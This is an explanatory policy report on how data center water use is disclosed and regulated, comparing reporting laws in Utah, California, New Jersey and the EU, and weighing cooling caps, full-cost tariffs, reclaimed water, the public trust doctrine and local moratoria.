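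Sarah Walling of the environmental group Clean Wisconsin told the Wisconsin Examiner that communities need to know a data center's water demand on "the hottest, driest days of the year" and how much water will be used elsewhere to generate its electricity. A company can't easily measure the water used for generation, because its electricity comes from many plants, but it can say how much electricity it will use and who will supply it. That is enough to make a rough estimate and to let neighbors find out whether a power plant will draw on their own river or aquifer.

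### How the forecasts stay hidden

Many local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, promising to keep a company's information confidential, before they learn much about its project. Researchers found that at least 80 percent of Virginia local governments dealing with data center proposals had signed one, according to Midwest Environmental Advocates, a nonprofit law center that sues for public records. The Western States Water Council's *Data Centers* reports that attendees at a May 2026 webinar for western state and federal agencies raised concerns about these agreements during permitting.

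Companies also apply under names that few residents would recognize. The Washington Post reported that officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks in 2018 for a data center by Sharka LLC and did not reveal until two months later that the company was Google. Meta used a subsidiary named Greater Kudu LLC for its Los Lunas site. Residents who don't know the real applicant can't check how much water its other data centers use.

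A trade-secret claim can keep water-use figures from the public even after a formal records request. Most states' laws protect information that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily learn it, as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Public records laws often let officials withhold such information. A nondisclosure agreement offers weaker protection because a city generally can't sign away its duties under a records law, but it gives officials a reason to consult the company before answering a request.

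Something similar happened in Racine, which supplies water to Microsoft's campus, although a city spokesperson said the city had no nondisclosure agreement with the company. Milwaukee Riverkeeper requested the water forecasts in February 2025. The group says the water utility's director told them the data was confidential and referred them to Microsoft. Wisconsin law requires officials to answer records requests "as soon as practicable and without delay", but after 210 days the group still had no figures. Midwest Environmental Advocates sued on the group's behalf on September 15 and announced the suit in *Environmental Groups Sue City of Racine for Public Records on Water Use* (2025).

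The city released the forecasts two days later. In its press release, the City of Racine (2025) blamed the delay on having to check with Microsoft that disclosure wouldn't violate "contractual agreements". The spokesperson told Wisconsin Public Radio that Microsoft had asked the city to treat certain documents as trade secrets but had now waived that request for the water data.

The timing suggests that the lawsuit worked, though the city may have been close to finishing its review. Because the city released the records so quickly, no judge decided whether a water forecast can be a trade secret, and another Wisconsin city can make the same claim. The figures also came too late to affect the decision to build, since Microsoft was due to finish the first phase by the end of 2026. The records show a peak for the later phases that is twice the earlier figure of 350,000 gallons a day, which Wisconsin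 Public Radio gives for the closed-loop system that would cool most of the campus. The two figures may not cover the same buildings.

State agencies withhold records as well. Wisconsin's Public Service Commission denied a request for data center records, citing confidentiality, according to Midwest Environmental Advocates' *Complaint Filed after Public Service Commission Denies Records Request, Claims Confidentiality*. In another Wisconsin case, records requests produced messages in which the developer Vantage complained to state officials about the requirement for a full environmental impact statement. News From The States reports that a lawsuit alleges the officials dropped the requirement after Vantage said it would "kill the project". The statement would normally have been one of the public's best sources of information about water.

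### Utah's HB 76, step by step

The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 76, took effect on May 6, 2026. They require water reporting only from data centers that begin operating on or after July 1, 2026, have at least 10,000 square feet of buildings and withdraw at least 75 acre-feet of water a year (about 24.4 million gallons). The Water Report's *New Law Mandates Utah Data Center Water Reporting* says the law reflects a compromise with operators.

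A data center running at full load all year reaches the 75 acre-foot threshold with about 10.6 megawatts of computing if its WUE is 1, and with about 29 megawatts at the national average of 0.36. The threshold covers most large sites that rely on evaporation, but it would miss Microsoft's Mount Pleasant campus, where the company expects to use only 26 acre-feet a year despite high peak use. Dry-cooled sites also fall below the threshold, so residents have no official figures to confirm that these sites use little water.

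As a first step, the city or county must notify the state's Division of Water Rights, the Division of Water Quality and the local water provider before it approves a new large data center. The law doesn't require a waiting period after this notice, so officials could send it the day before they vote.

The operator must tell the water provider in writing, between 90 and 360 days before construction starts, how much water the site will consume, so the provider can judge whether the location is suitable. The operator also sends the Division of Water Rights an estimate of its yearly withdrawal and its plans for treating discharges, changing their temperature, and reusing or replacing water. An earlier draft would have given providers 180 days' notice, according to UASD's *House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee* (2026). Ninety days is enough for a competent utility to check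 a forecast. The bigger problem is that the deadline depends on when construction starts, which may be months after the city approved the project.

This step also relies on the operator's own estimate, which nobody has to check. An operator that expects to use 74 acre-feet doesn't have to file anything.

Once the site is open, the operator reports its actual withdrawals for each calendar year by the following July 1, along with its efforts to save water and prevent pollution. An operator is exempt if the state engineer's rules already require it to report water data under another statute, even if that report covers only part of its use.

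The Division of Water Rights must then publish each data center's withdrawals by September 1, "not in the aggregate". This is the best part of HB 76. An operator can ask the state to keep its discharge and conservation plans confidential, but not the volume it withdraws, so Utah has avoided the argument that delayed the Racine forecasts. The state publishes the confidential details only as anonymous county totals, which won't hide much in a county with a single large data center.

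Publication can be slow, though, because the September deadline covers information for the previous calendar year. If a company filed its estimate in January 2027 and started building in April, a literal reading would give the state until September 2028 to post the number. Residents could ask for it sooner under the state's records law.

The law probably covers a data center that uses city water, though the text is unclear. The statute refers to a facility's "withdrawal" without defining the word, and it is the city that takes the water from the river. But the duty to notify the water provider would make little sense if the law excluded data centers on city water. In *Data Centers & Water Rights*, the state engineer, Wilhelmsen (2026), describes the threshold as 75 acre-feet of water used, which includes purchased water.

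If an operator misses a report or leaves it incomplete, the division must send a notice before it can impose a fine of up to $100 a day. At seven cents a kilowatt-hour, the 100-megawatt site from the earlier examples spends $100 on electricity for its computers every 51 seconds. An operator that never reported would owe at most $36,500 a year, less than many companies would pay a lawyer to fight the disclosure. The state engineer can also ask a court to enforce a final order, which a company would take more seriously than the fine, but neighbors can't join the case.

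Other states have considered larger fines. Anderson and Stellato reprint a South Carolina bill, pending in June 2026, that would charge up to $10,000 for each day a report is late and another $10,000 for false information. A full year's delay could cost $3.65 million, which is about 6 percent of what the 100-megawatt site spends on electricity for its computers and would be enough to matter to a large company.

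### California's second attempt

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a water reporting bill by legislator Diane Papan in 2025. He was reluctant to impose "rigid reporting requirements about operational details" without knowing the effect on businesses and consumers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). On September 21, 2026, with opposition to data centers growing across the state, he signed two other bills by Papan. They were part of a package of seven, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development*. Both take effect on January 1, 2027.

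The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026), applies to data centers of every size. Before applying for a first business license or permit, the owner must tell its water supplier where the water will come from and how much it expects to use on the maximum day, in the maximum month and in an average year. The owner must include the same figures in its application to the city or county. When renewing the license, the owner must report the type of cooling and the previous year's actual water use by source. This rule also covers existing data centers, at least where the local government requires a license and renews it.

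The renewal report doesn't include actual water use on the peak day, so a city could know how much a company predicted it would use on its hottest day without learning how much it used. The utility's meters may have recorded it, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare that figure with the forecast.

Legislators also weakened the bill before it passed by removing a requirement that owners report indirect water use, meaning the water used to generate their electricity. The requirement appears in the version that Anderson and Stellato reprint. Under the final law, owners must still report both "total" and "direct" water use, but without the indirect category, it is no longer clear how the two differ.

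Unusually, owners report under penalty of perjury, a felony in California punishable by up to four years in prison. This threatens the person who signs more than Utah's fine does, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the signer knew the information was false. The final text requires only a "good faith estimate" before opening, and an honest forecast that turns out far too low isn't perjury. The renewal figures come from meters, so it would be easier to prove that one was false.

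The second law probably matters more. Under *AB 2469* (GovBuddy, 2026), a city or county can't approve a new data center, or an expansion that raises its peak water use, until the applicant provides its projected water use and a water supply assessment. The assessment examines whether the supplier has enough water for the project in normal and dry years. An applicant that withholds this information therefore can't get a permit, a penalty that matters to a project of any size.

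AB 2469 also covers "ministerial" permits, like the ones Imperial County used for its data center. Under the new law, the county would have needed the water information before approving them, even if it didn't have to study the project's other effects. The law's final text does not ban data centers over certain groundwater basins, though GovBuddy's summary says it does.

Associations of California's cities and counties opposed AB 2469, arguing that it interfered with their own permit procedures. The law prevents cities and counties from approving a data center without water use figures, but it doesn't require approval once the figures are provided.

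Neither law requires anyone to publish the information. CalMatters warned that water use disclosed under the 2025 bill "may elude public access", and that risk remains. A resident who wants to compare data centers may have to request files from dozens of cities, and may face a trade-secret claim in each.

Michael Kiparsky, a water researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the state to post the data in one place and send experts to help small towns interpret it. He called the bills "necessary, but not sufficient", according to LAist's *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year*. Legislators had removed a requirement for state guidance to local governments, which would have cost an estimated $2 million in the first year and $1 million a year after that, according to an Assembly analysis. This was a poor saving, because a peak-day forecast doesn't help a town much if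 it doesn't know how much spare capacity its own treatment plant has.

### New Jersey's twice-yearly reports

New Jersey's first reporting bill also failed, after Governor Phil Murphy conditionally vetoed it in October 2025 (BillSponsor's *New Jersey Senate Bill 4293* (2025)). His successor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a new version, S3379, on August 27, 2026.

New Jersey requires data center operators to report their water use to the Board of Public Utilities every six months, according to *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (McKillop and McGowan, 2026). The law covers nearly every data center in the state, new or old, except those that health care providers run mainly for themselves. Each report must include total and peak daily water input, the sources, and whether the water is drinking water or reclaimed. It must also include any agreement with a public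 water system, a kind of contract that cities elsewhere keep confidential.

The board has 30 days to publish each report. Data centers open for at least a year had to file their first reports by November 27, 2026, so their figures should appear by late December.

It isn't certain how much of each report the public will see. McKillop and McGowan expect most of it to be public. A New Jersey Monitor story on the site Good Good Good says the board will release a summary and that the law limits access to the rest. The confusion comes from the wording of the bill as introduced, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026). It orders the board to publish the main report, but two sentences later it makes information submitted under "this subsection" confidential without making clear which information it means.

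The narrower reading is more sensible, because otherwise the duty to publish would have very little effect. Under it, the confidential part covers efficiency measures such as water usage effectiveness (WUE), which only data centers with state financial incentives have to report. But operators have to report their water input and computing electricity in the public part, so anyone could calculate WUE by dividing the first figure by the second.

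The law's main weakness is that it does nothing before a data center opens. Jaclyn Rhoads, who leads a local conservation group, complained that the reports will come "after the damage is done". The reports could still help the next town by showing how much water similar buildings use on a hot day. Another critic, Ben Dziobek, pointed out that nobody has to audit the figures. The bill as introduced had no fine for failing to report, and McKillop and McGowan don't mention one in the final law. The reporting requirement ends three years after a facility's first report, unless the board makes it permanent.

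### The European Union's database

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers much smaller sites, applying to any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. At a WUE of 1, a 500-kilowatt site would use about 3.6 acre-feet a year, a twentieth of Utah's threshold. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in March 2024, operators report to a central database their total water input for the year and how much of it was drinking water. They don't have to report their water use on the peak day, and because they report on a completed year, the reports come too late to inform the decision to build.

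The directive requires operators to make their water use public, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. However, the Commission's 2024 rules keep the database's figures for individual data centers confidential and make public only the totals for each country and for the whole EU. Officials can use these totals to see whether the industry is becoming more efficient, but an irrigator on Spain's Canal Imperial can't use them to find out how much water Amazon takes in August. Each member country sets its own penalties.

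The table compares the four designs.

| | Utah | California (both laws) | New Jersey | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers water bought from a city | Yes, as the state applies it | Yes | Yes, including the contract | Yes |
| Shows the peak day | No | Forecast only | Actual | No |
| Comes before approval | Not necessarily | Yes | No | No |
| Publishes figures for each site | Yes, yearly withdrawals | No duty to publish | Probably | No |
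| Penalty | Up to $100 a day | No permit; perjury | No fine in the original bill | Varies by country |

None of the four gives residents everything they need, but a state could combine their best parts. It could ask for forecasts of water use before approval, as California does, ask for actual peak use, as New Jersey does, and publish the figures for each site, as Utah does. It would also have to ask for the volume of water returned, which none of the four clearly requires. Without that figure, people downstream can't tell how much water a data center consumes.

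A state could also collect the reports from the utility instead of the data center. A Michigan bill in Anderson and Stellato's survey would make public water suppliers report each data center's yearly use to the state. The supplier already meters and bills the data center, and it has less reason to understate the figure. This wouldn't cover private wells, though, and the utility may not know about every connection, as Fayette County's missing meters show.

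### The operators' case for confidentiality

Early in a project, a company has good reason to hide its plans. If landowners learn that a large technology company is buying, they will raise their prices, and a rival may bid for the same land or electricity. But the developer usually controls the land by the time a council votes, so this argument is then much weaker. A city could also publish the water forecast without naming the company, though residents would be unable to check the company's record elsewhere.

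Operators also worry that competitors could use water figures to estimate how many computers a site has. A yearly volume alone doesn't show much, because company averages for WUE range from 0.06 to 1.36, so the same volume could come from sites whose electricity use differs 23-fold. Knowing the cooling type narrows this range. Electricity figures show far more, so operators have a better case against the part of New Jersey's law that covers electricity. Microsoft waived its claim in Racine, which suggests that it didn't consider the water forecasts very sensitive.

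Security is a weaker argument for withholding water-use volumes, because a disclosure law can exempt maps of pipes and valves and still require disclosure of peak-day use. In The Dalles, the city went to court to keep Google's water use confidential as a trade secret, though a company executive later said the aim had been to protect physical security.

New Jersey 101.5 reported that critics of the state's earlier reporting bill called it redundant and said it could hurt the industry. Utilities already have much of the information, but residents in Racine could see it only after a lawsuit.

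Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, told CalMatters that reporting rules should also apply to similar commercial and industrial users, which would give "context and a holistic view of water demands". This is reasonable, because a council deciding whether it can serve a data center should also know how much water other large users, such as a local food processor, take on the same hot day.

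A Wisconsin bill that Anderson and Stellato listed as pending in June 2026 partly meets this objection. It would require a water utility to notify the state when a customer in any industry expects to account for 25 percent of the utility's water use. This would apply to a company like Google in The Dalles. The threshold would have to be much lower in a large city, where a data center could use a tenth of the supply without anyone having to report it.

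## Cooling limits, prices and pauses on building

Reporting laws do not limit how much water an operator can buy and evaporate. To change what companies build, legislators have proposed limits on cooling and higher charges for large users. Hundreds of local governments have stopped approving data centers, usually for a fixed period.

### Iowa's cap and South Carolina's ban

The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2001*, a bill from the 2026 session, would cap a new data center's WUE at 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour. The cap is demanding but achievable, since company averages already go as low as 0.06. The operator could use any cooling system that met it. The 100-megawatt site from the earlier examples could take up to 142 acre-feet a year, compared with 710 at a WUE of 1. A company that expanded an old data center would have to bring the whole facility under the cap. This is a strong provision,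 since most cooling proposals don't cover existing sites, but it might also persuade the company to build on new land instead.

Because the cap is a yearly average, a site that evaporates water only in hot weather could meet it and still strain the town's pipes. The data center planned in Leesburg, Virginia, would average 0.14 liters per kilowatt-hour over the year, well under the cap, but would reach 1.15 at its peak. The cap also doesn't limit total water use. A one-gigawatt campus at 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour would use twice as much water as the 100-megawatt site at 1. A utility would still need to write yearly and daily limits on water use into its contract.

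The *South Carolina Data Center Responsibility Act* (2025), or H. 4583, is much stricter. It would require every data center over 5,000 square feet to use a closed loop with "zero net water withdrawal". It would also ban evaporative cooling, groundwater pumping and the use of city water for cooling. Only minimal losses would be allowed, and regulators would define them. The bill doesn't specify where an operator would get the water to fill the loop initially.

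Other conditions would make H. 4583 close to a ban on large data centers. Each site would have to generate all its own electricity without a grid connection and employ one full-time worker on site for every 1,000 square feet. Microsoft's revised plan for Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would need about 5,800 workers under the staffing rule. The bill stalled. In spring 2026, the SC Policy Council's *S.C. Senate waters down data center reform* reported that only two data center bills had received a hearing, and H. 4583 wasn't one of them. WRHI's *SC Senate Committee Advances First Major Data Center Regulation Bill* (2026) reported that a Senate committee advanced a bill in April with performance-based water standards, which are closer to Iowa's approach.

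### Water saved on site and used at the power plant

Because a data center that gives up evaporative cooling needs more electricity, the power plants that supply it may consume more water. The extra electricity that would cancel the saving, as a share of what the computers use, is:

$$\text{Break-even} = \frac{\text{WUE before} - \text{WUE after}}{\text{EWIF}}$$

EWIF is the water used to supply each kilowatt-hour of electricity. The table's national average comes from Shehabi and colleagues, and the other rows come from ITIF.

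| Electricity supply | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Break-even, WUE from 1 to 0 | Break-even, WUE from 0.2 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest, with much hydropower | 7.9 | 13% | 2.5% |
| U.S. average, including hydropower | 4.52 | 22% | 4.4% |
| Average fuel-burning or nuclear plant | 1.8 | 56% | 11% |
| California, with much solar power | 0.5 | 203% | 41% |

The actual increase in power use is probably below most of the figures in the third column. Han and colleagues' estimate that evaporative cooling saves 25 to 35 percent applies to summer peaks, and dry coolers need much less extra power in mild weather. If the increase averaged 10 percent over the year, the 100-megawatt site would save 710 acre-feet of water, while power plants on the average grid would consume about 320 acre-feet more. The row for the Pacific Northwest also exaggerates the problem, because a reservoir loses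 water from its surface whether or not one more data center draws power from the dam.

The last column supports a cap like Iowa's over a total ban. Going from 0.2 to zero saves only 142 acre-feet, and the operator must give up evaporative cooling in the hottest hours, when dry cooling needs the most extra power. On the average grid, total water use would rise if this step took more than 4.4 percent extra electricity. But the argument is getting weaker as chips improve. ITIF reports that Nvidia's Rubin systems accept liquid at 113°F (45°C), which a dry cooler can supply in most weather with little extra power.

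A dry county may want to save water on site even when national water use rises, because the power plant may be on a river with plenty of water. South Carolina's bill would remove that advantage by putting the power plant at the data center. An average steam plant supplying the 100-megawatt site would consume about 1,260 acre-feet a year, more than cooling towers at the data center would use. The bill's ban on evaporation presumably covers the plant too, so the company would have to use dry cooling there or choose a source such as solar power. ITIF says dry-cooled plants perform poorly above 80°F, so they would supply less electricity on hot afternoons, just when the data center needed more.

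Companies keep evaporating water because the extra electricity needed to save it costs more than the water. Ten percent more power would cost the 100-megawatt site about $6.1 million a year at seven cents a kilowatt-hour, or $8,600 for each acre-foot saved. Even Fermi America's high water price in Amarillo is only about $2,840 an acre-foot. Iowa's proposed fine of up to $10,000 a day would total at most $3.65 million a year, so a company might rather pay it than comply. The bill would also let the state suspend the data center's permits, which is a stronger threat.

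### Charging large users the full cost

Some utilities charge every customer the same price per gallon. Others charge more per gallon as a customer's use rises, to encourage conservation, or less, to attract industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) describes full cost recovery as setting rates high enough to cover a water system's operation, maintenance and construction. A utility can recover its full costs and still overcharge households if their rates pay for a treatment plant built for one data center.

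Missouri's *House Bill No. 3364* would have required city utilities and public water districts to create a separate tariff for any customer likely to use more than 2 million gallons a day or 80 percent of the system's available capacity. The tariff would have had to reflect that customer's share of the costs and keep unreasonable costs out of other customers' bills. Private water companies would instead have needed a contract approved by the state's utility commission.

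The second threshold is the important one for a small town. The 100-megawatt site uses 1.4 million gallons on its peak day, which is below the 2 million gallon threshold. Eighty percent of the average small-town surplus of 840,000 gallons a day is 672,000 gallons. The site would exceed that on its peak day but not on an average day, when it uses 630,000 gallons. The bill doesn't specify which day counts, or whether "available" means unused.

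A separate tariff can still go wrong if it charges only by the gallon. The table compares the two versions of the 100-megawatt site from the discussion of peak demand, one with cooling towers and one that evaporates water mainly in hot weather. It assumes that new capacity costs $25 million per million gallons a day, the middle of Han and colleagues' range, and that the town borrows the money for 20 years at 5 percent.

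| | Cooling towers | Evaporation mainly in hot weather |
|---|---|---|
| Water used in a year (gallons) | 231 million | 32 million |
| Peak day (gallons) | 1.4 million | 730,000 |
| Cost of new capacity | $35 million | $18.3 million |
| Yearly loan payment | $2.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Loan payment per 1,000 gallons | $12 | $46 |

If the town charged both sites $12 per 1,000 gallons, the one with lower yearly use would pay less than $400,000 toward a $1.5 million loan payment, and residents would owe the rest. The town should charge for the peak-day capacity each customer reserves, as electric utilities often do. The town also needs a minimum payment that continues if the company leaves early, which Amarillo's contract with Fermi lacks.

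A charge of $12 per 1,000 gallons comes to about $4,000 an acre-foot. That is less than half the $8,600 that dry cooling would cost in extra electricity, so full-cost pricing would change the cooling design only if dry cooling raised electricity use by less than about 5 percent. Full-cost pricing mainly protects the utility's other customers. It does little for a farmer downstream, because the company pays for the utility's pipes and treatment but not for the water that no longer reaches the farm.

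HB 3364 would also have created a permit system to protect other water users, with the exemption for public water systems described earlier. The state would have had to check that a withdrawal wouldn't interfere with existing or projected uses. Permits would have lasted five years, but in a drought emergency the state would have had to review them all and could have revoked any that harmed other uses. The bill died in May 2026 without a floor debate, according to *‘They’re already here’* (Sewell and Quinn, 2026). Missouri already has similar protection for electricity customers. A 2025 law requires electricity rates for large users, and two of the state's three regulated electric companies have them, according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Utility Tariffs for Large Load Customers in Missouri*.

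Tax breaks could give a state more influence over cooling than any water price. If the 100-megawatt site's computers cost $3 billion, a rough guess, an exemption from a 6 percent sales tax would be worth $180 million, enough to pay for 29 years of the extra electricity. A state could make the exemption conditional on a WUE cap and a daily maximum, and a company that disliked the terms could decline it. South Carolina's H. 4583 would prohibit tax incentives altogether, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has discussed ending the state's sales tax subsidy with legislators, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. Ending a subsidy saves public money, but it leaves the state with no exemption to withhold from a company that chooses cooling towers. Competition also weakens a state's ability to set conditions, since a neighboring state can offer the same exemption without them.

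### When reclaimed water helps a river

Companies and governments both favor using treated wastewater for cooling. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made data center cooling a priority in its latest plan for water reuse, according to DLA Piper (2026). Florida requires the use of treated wastewater in some cases, and Iowa's bill encourages it, especially when the wastewater would otherwise go straight into a river. Diverting that wastewater could harm people downstream, who often rely on it for their water supply.

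Suppose a river carries 300 units of water to a city's intake. The city takes 100 and returns 88 through its treatment plant a few miles downstream. A data center then evaporates 20 units of either the city's drinking water, which requires the city to withdraw more, or its treated wastewater.

| River flow | No data center | Drinking water | Reclaimed water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the intake and the treatment plant | 200 | 180 | 200 |
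| Below the treatment plant | 288 | 268 | 268 |

Using reclaimed water for cooling protects the stretch of river between the city's intake and its treatment plant, and it spares the drinking water system. But a farmer below the plant loses 20 units whether the data center uses reclaimed or fresh water. If the city discharges its wastewater into the ocean, nobody downstream depends on it, so reuse has almost no downside. A city on an inland river should treat reuse as a new consumptive use and check who relies on the discharge.

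In *Arizona Public Service Co. v. Long* (1989), the Arizona Supreme Court let cities around Phoenix sell their wastewater to cool the Palo Verde nuclear plant, although ranchers and farmers downstream had been using it. The court held that the cities had no duty to keep discharging it. In California, by contrast, the owner of a treatment plant needs state approval before redirecting wastewater if the change would reduce the flow in a stream, and existing water users can object.

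Reclaimed water also tends to carry more dissolved minerals than drinking water, so the operator may have to treat it again or drain the cooling tower more often. A cap like Iowa's counts every liter the same, which could discourage the reuse that the bill recommends. ITIF would give operators credit for using reclaimed water, but a state should limit the credit to places where nobody needs the return flow.

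### Reopening old rights under the public trust

Cooling limits and tariffs mostly affect new projects, but a city may supply a data center under a water right from 1925. The public trust doctrine is one way to reconsider such a right. Under this common-law principle, the state holds navigable waters in trust for the public and can't simply give them away.

In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court applied the public trust doctrine to water rights. The state had let Los Angeles divert almost all the water from four of the five streams that fed Mono Lake. By the time of the case, the lake's surface had shrunk by about a third, and coyotes could walk to an island where gulls nested. The court held that the state must consider the public trust when it allocates water and protect it whenever feasible. Nobody can acquire a permanent right to take water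 in a way that harms the trust, so the state can revisit old allocations, generally without paying compensation.

A public trust lawsuit could affect a data center through the city that supplies its water. In 2018, a California appeals court extended the public trust doctrine to wells that drain a navigable river, so groundwater pumping for cooling could also come under review.

The ruling has limits even in California. The state may still approve a harmful diversion if the public need is great enough. It didn't set new limits on Los Angeles until 1994, eleven years after the ruling, and few data center operators would wait that long to learn how much water they could use. In 2025 the lake was still several feet below its target. The doctrine also protects the lake, its wildlife and public access, not competing users, so a court could cut the farm's 1890 right as readily as the city's.

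Other western states have mostly declined to follow California on the public trust doctrine. In 1996, Idaho's legislature barred the use of the doctrine against water rights. Nevada's supreme court held in 2020 that the doctrine covers existing rights, but that the state can't use it to reallocate rights that courts have already settled.

### Hundreds of pauses and a few delayed projects

A moratorium stops officials from approving projects for a fixed time, usually while they write new rules. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that local governments had adopted more than 300 moratoria and permanent bans since 2023, most of them in 2026. In August, the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited the news site Heatmap's count of more than 530 local laws. That count includes laws that only restrict data centers, so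 it doesn't show that bans nearly doubled over the summer.

Only New York has a statewide moratorium on large data centers. Maine's legislature passed one first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it made no exception for a project with strong local support in the town of Jay, according to Deseret News (2026). On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The pause lasts up to a year while the state studies the industry's effects, including its water use. The agency must also assess whether large water users in general need new rules, and any such rules may outlast the pause.

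So far, the local pauses have delayed very little construction. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that projects in areas with moratoria total about 21 gigawatts, but that only three of them, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The pauses usually don't cover a project's site or permit, or they come too late to affect it. A company that already has its zoning or has started building can generally continue, according to the Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. Most bans are also in metropolitan areas, while most planned data centers are in rural ones, according to Tilton's *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026).

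The estimate excludes a pause by Texas's environmental agency, and it can't count projects that companies never proposed because of a ban. Local campaigns also led to the cancellation of 20 projects worth $41.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Water Foundation. ITIF's figure for the same quarter is more than $130 billion, but it includes projects that were only delayed.

In August 2026, Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, halted new data center connections to the state's main grid until officials finish an audit. That order may affect far more construction than all the local pauses. BloombergNEF analysts said it put almost 49.8 gigawatts at risk of delay, about 20 percent of the national pipeline, according to Utility Dive. Local governments rarely control anything as essential to a project as a grid connection, unless they run the only water system that can serve it.

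A local moratorium can keep data centers out of one city but may do little for the wider region. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, partly because residents feared for their water supply, and made it effectively permanent in May 2026. The developer there, CRG, proposed a $6 billion data center in Festus, south of St. Louis. Sewell and Quinn report that Festus voters removed four council members who had supported the project, but the new council still has to deal with it.

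A pause is most useful if the government writes better rules before it ends. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days, and cites Groton, Connecticut, which used a one-year moratorium to prepare a ban on data centers over 12,500 square feet. For water, 180 days may be too short, because a pause from October to March ends before the town has measured its peak demand in a hot summer or seen how far its wells drop. The government also has to justify the pause. Imperial County's pause failed in court because the county hadn't shown an immediate threat.

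Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that slowing construction won't reduce the demand for computing, and that legislators should concentrate on safeguards. That is right about national demand, but for a town with no spare treatment capacity, a year's delay may be the only way to write a tariff before a company applies.

### What the federal government leaves to the states

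Federal policy is mainly meant to speed up construction. President Donald Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with their power supply. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available, and directs the EPA to revise rules that slow these projects, including rules under the Clean Water Act. The order doesn't grant water rights, so a company building on federal land in Idaho would still need a water right from the state or water from a local supplier.

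On June 10, 2026, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the agency would set no nationwide environmental requirements for data centers and make no recommendations, according to Guillén's *EPA won’t set nationwide standards for data centers* (2026). Zeldin argued that states and communities know best what works for them. The lack of federal requirements changes little for water quantity, because the Clean Water Act leaves water allocation to the states. Going without recommendations could matter more to a small town with no hydrologist. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* notes that existing pollution rules still apply and that residents can sue to enforce them.

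Congress has given more serious consideration to measuring water use than to limiting it. The *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4213) would require data centers with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts to report their monthly water use, its source, and a five-year forecast. Operators would report to the EPA and two federal departments if their state had no program, and could face fines of $20,000 a day. The monthly figures would show summer demand, but the national report would contain only combined figures, and the bill wouldn't limit water use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national halt to data center projects until Congress regulates AI, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. Their condition concerns AI in general, so meeting it wouldn't necessarily resolve disputes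 over water.

### State standards or a local power to refuse

ITIF agrees that the federal government shouldn't set a national water limit, but it wants each state to set a maximum water consumption per megawatt-hour of computing. States would adjust the limit for climate and size, make it stricter in basins short of water, and update it every three to five years. Companies could choose how to meet it. Large projects would also need a joint review of their water and electricity, and a plan for cutting water use in a drought.

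This standard is better designed than either Iowa's uniform cap or South Carolina's ban. Because it includes the water used to generate electricity, it would stop a company from moving its consumption to a power plant on the same river. The standard is neutral about cooling technology, but not about industry. ITIF presents its proposals as rules for data centers and other large industrial users, and a standard based on megawatt-hours of computing can't be applied to a paper mill. The state would need a separate standard for each industry, or a limit on total withdrawals that covers them all.

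The Water Foundation supports many of the same measures, including disclosure, designs that suit local conditions, and making developers pay their full costs. It differs in wanting communities to have the power, with technical help from national organizations, to block even projects that meet every standard. It also warns against reading its proposals as a checklist for a good data center. ITIF sees water as "a convenient hook" for people who oppose data centers or AI for other reasons.

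A state water standard is probably more useful to a downstream farmer than a local power to refuse data centers, because a town that wants the tax revenue may approve a project that harms people outside its limits, like the farmers beside Amarillo's well field. The power to refuse matters more to residents of the host town, because no water standard covers noise, tax breaks or the loss of farmland.

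A state could set a minimum standard that no town can waive and still let towns turn down projects that meet it. Developers would face more uncertainty, and some towns would refuse projects that would not harm their rivers. But if a town could refuse a data center simply because its residents don't want one, opponents would have less reason to present every objection as a dispute about water.
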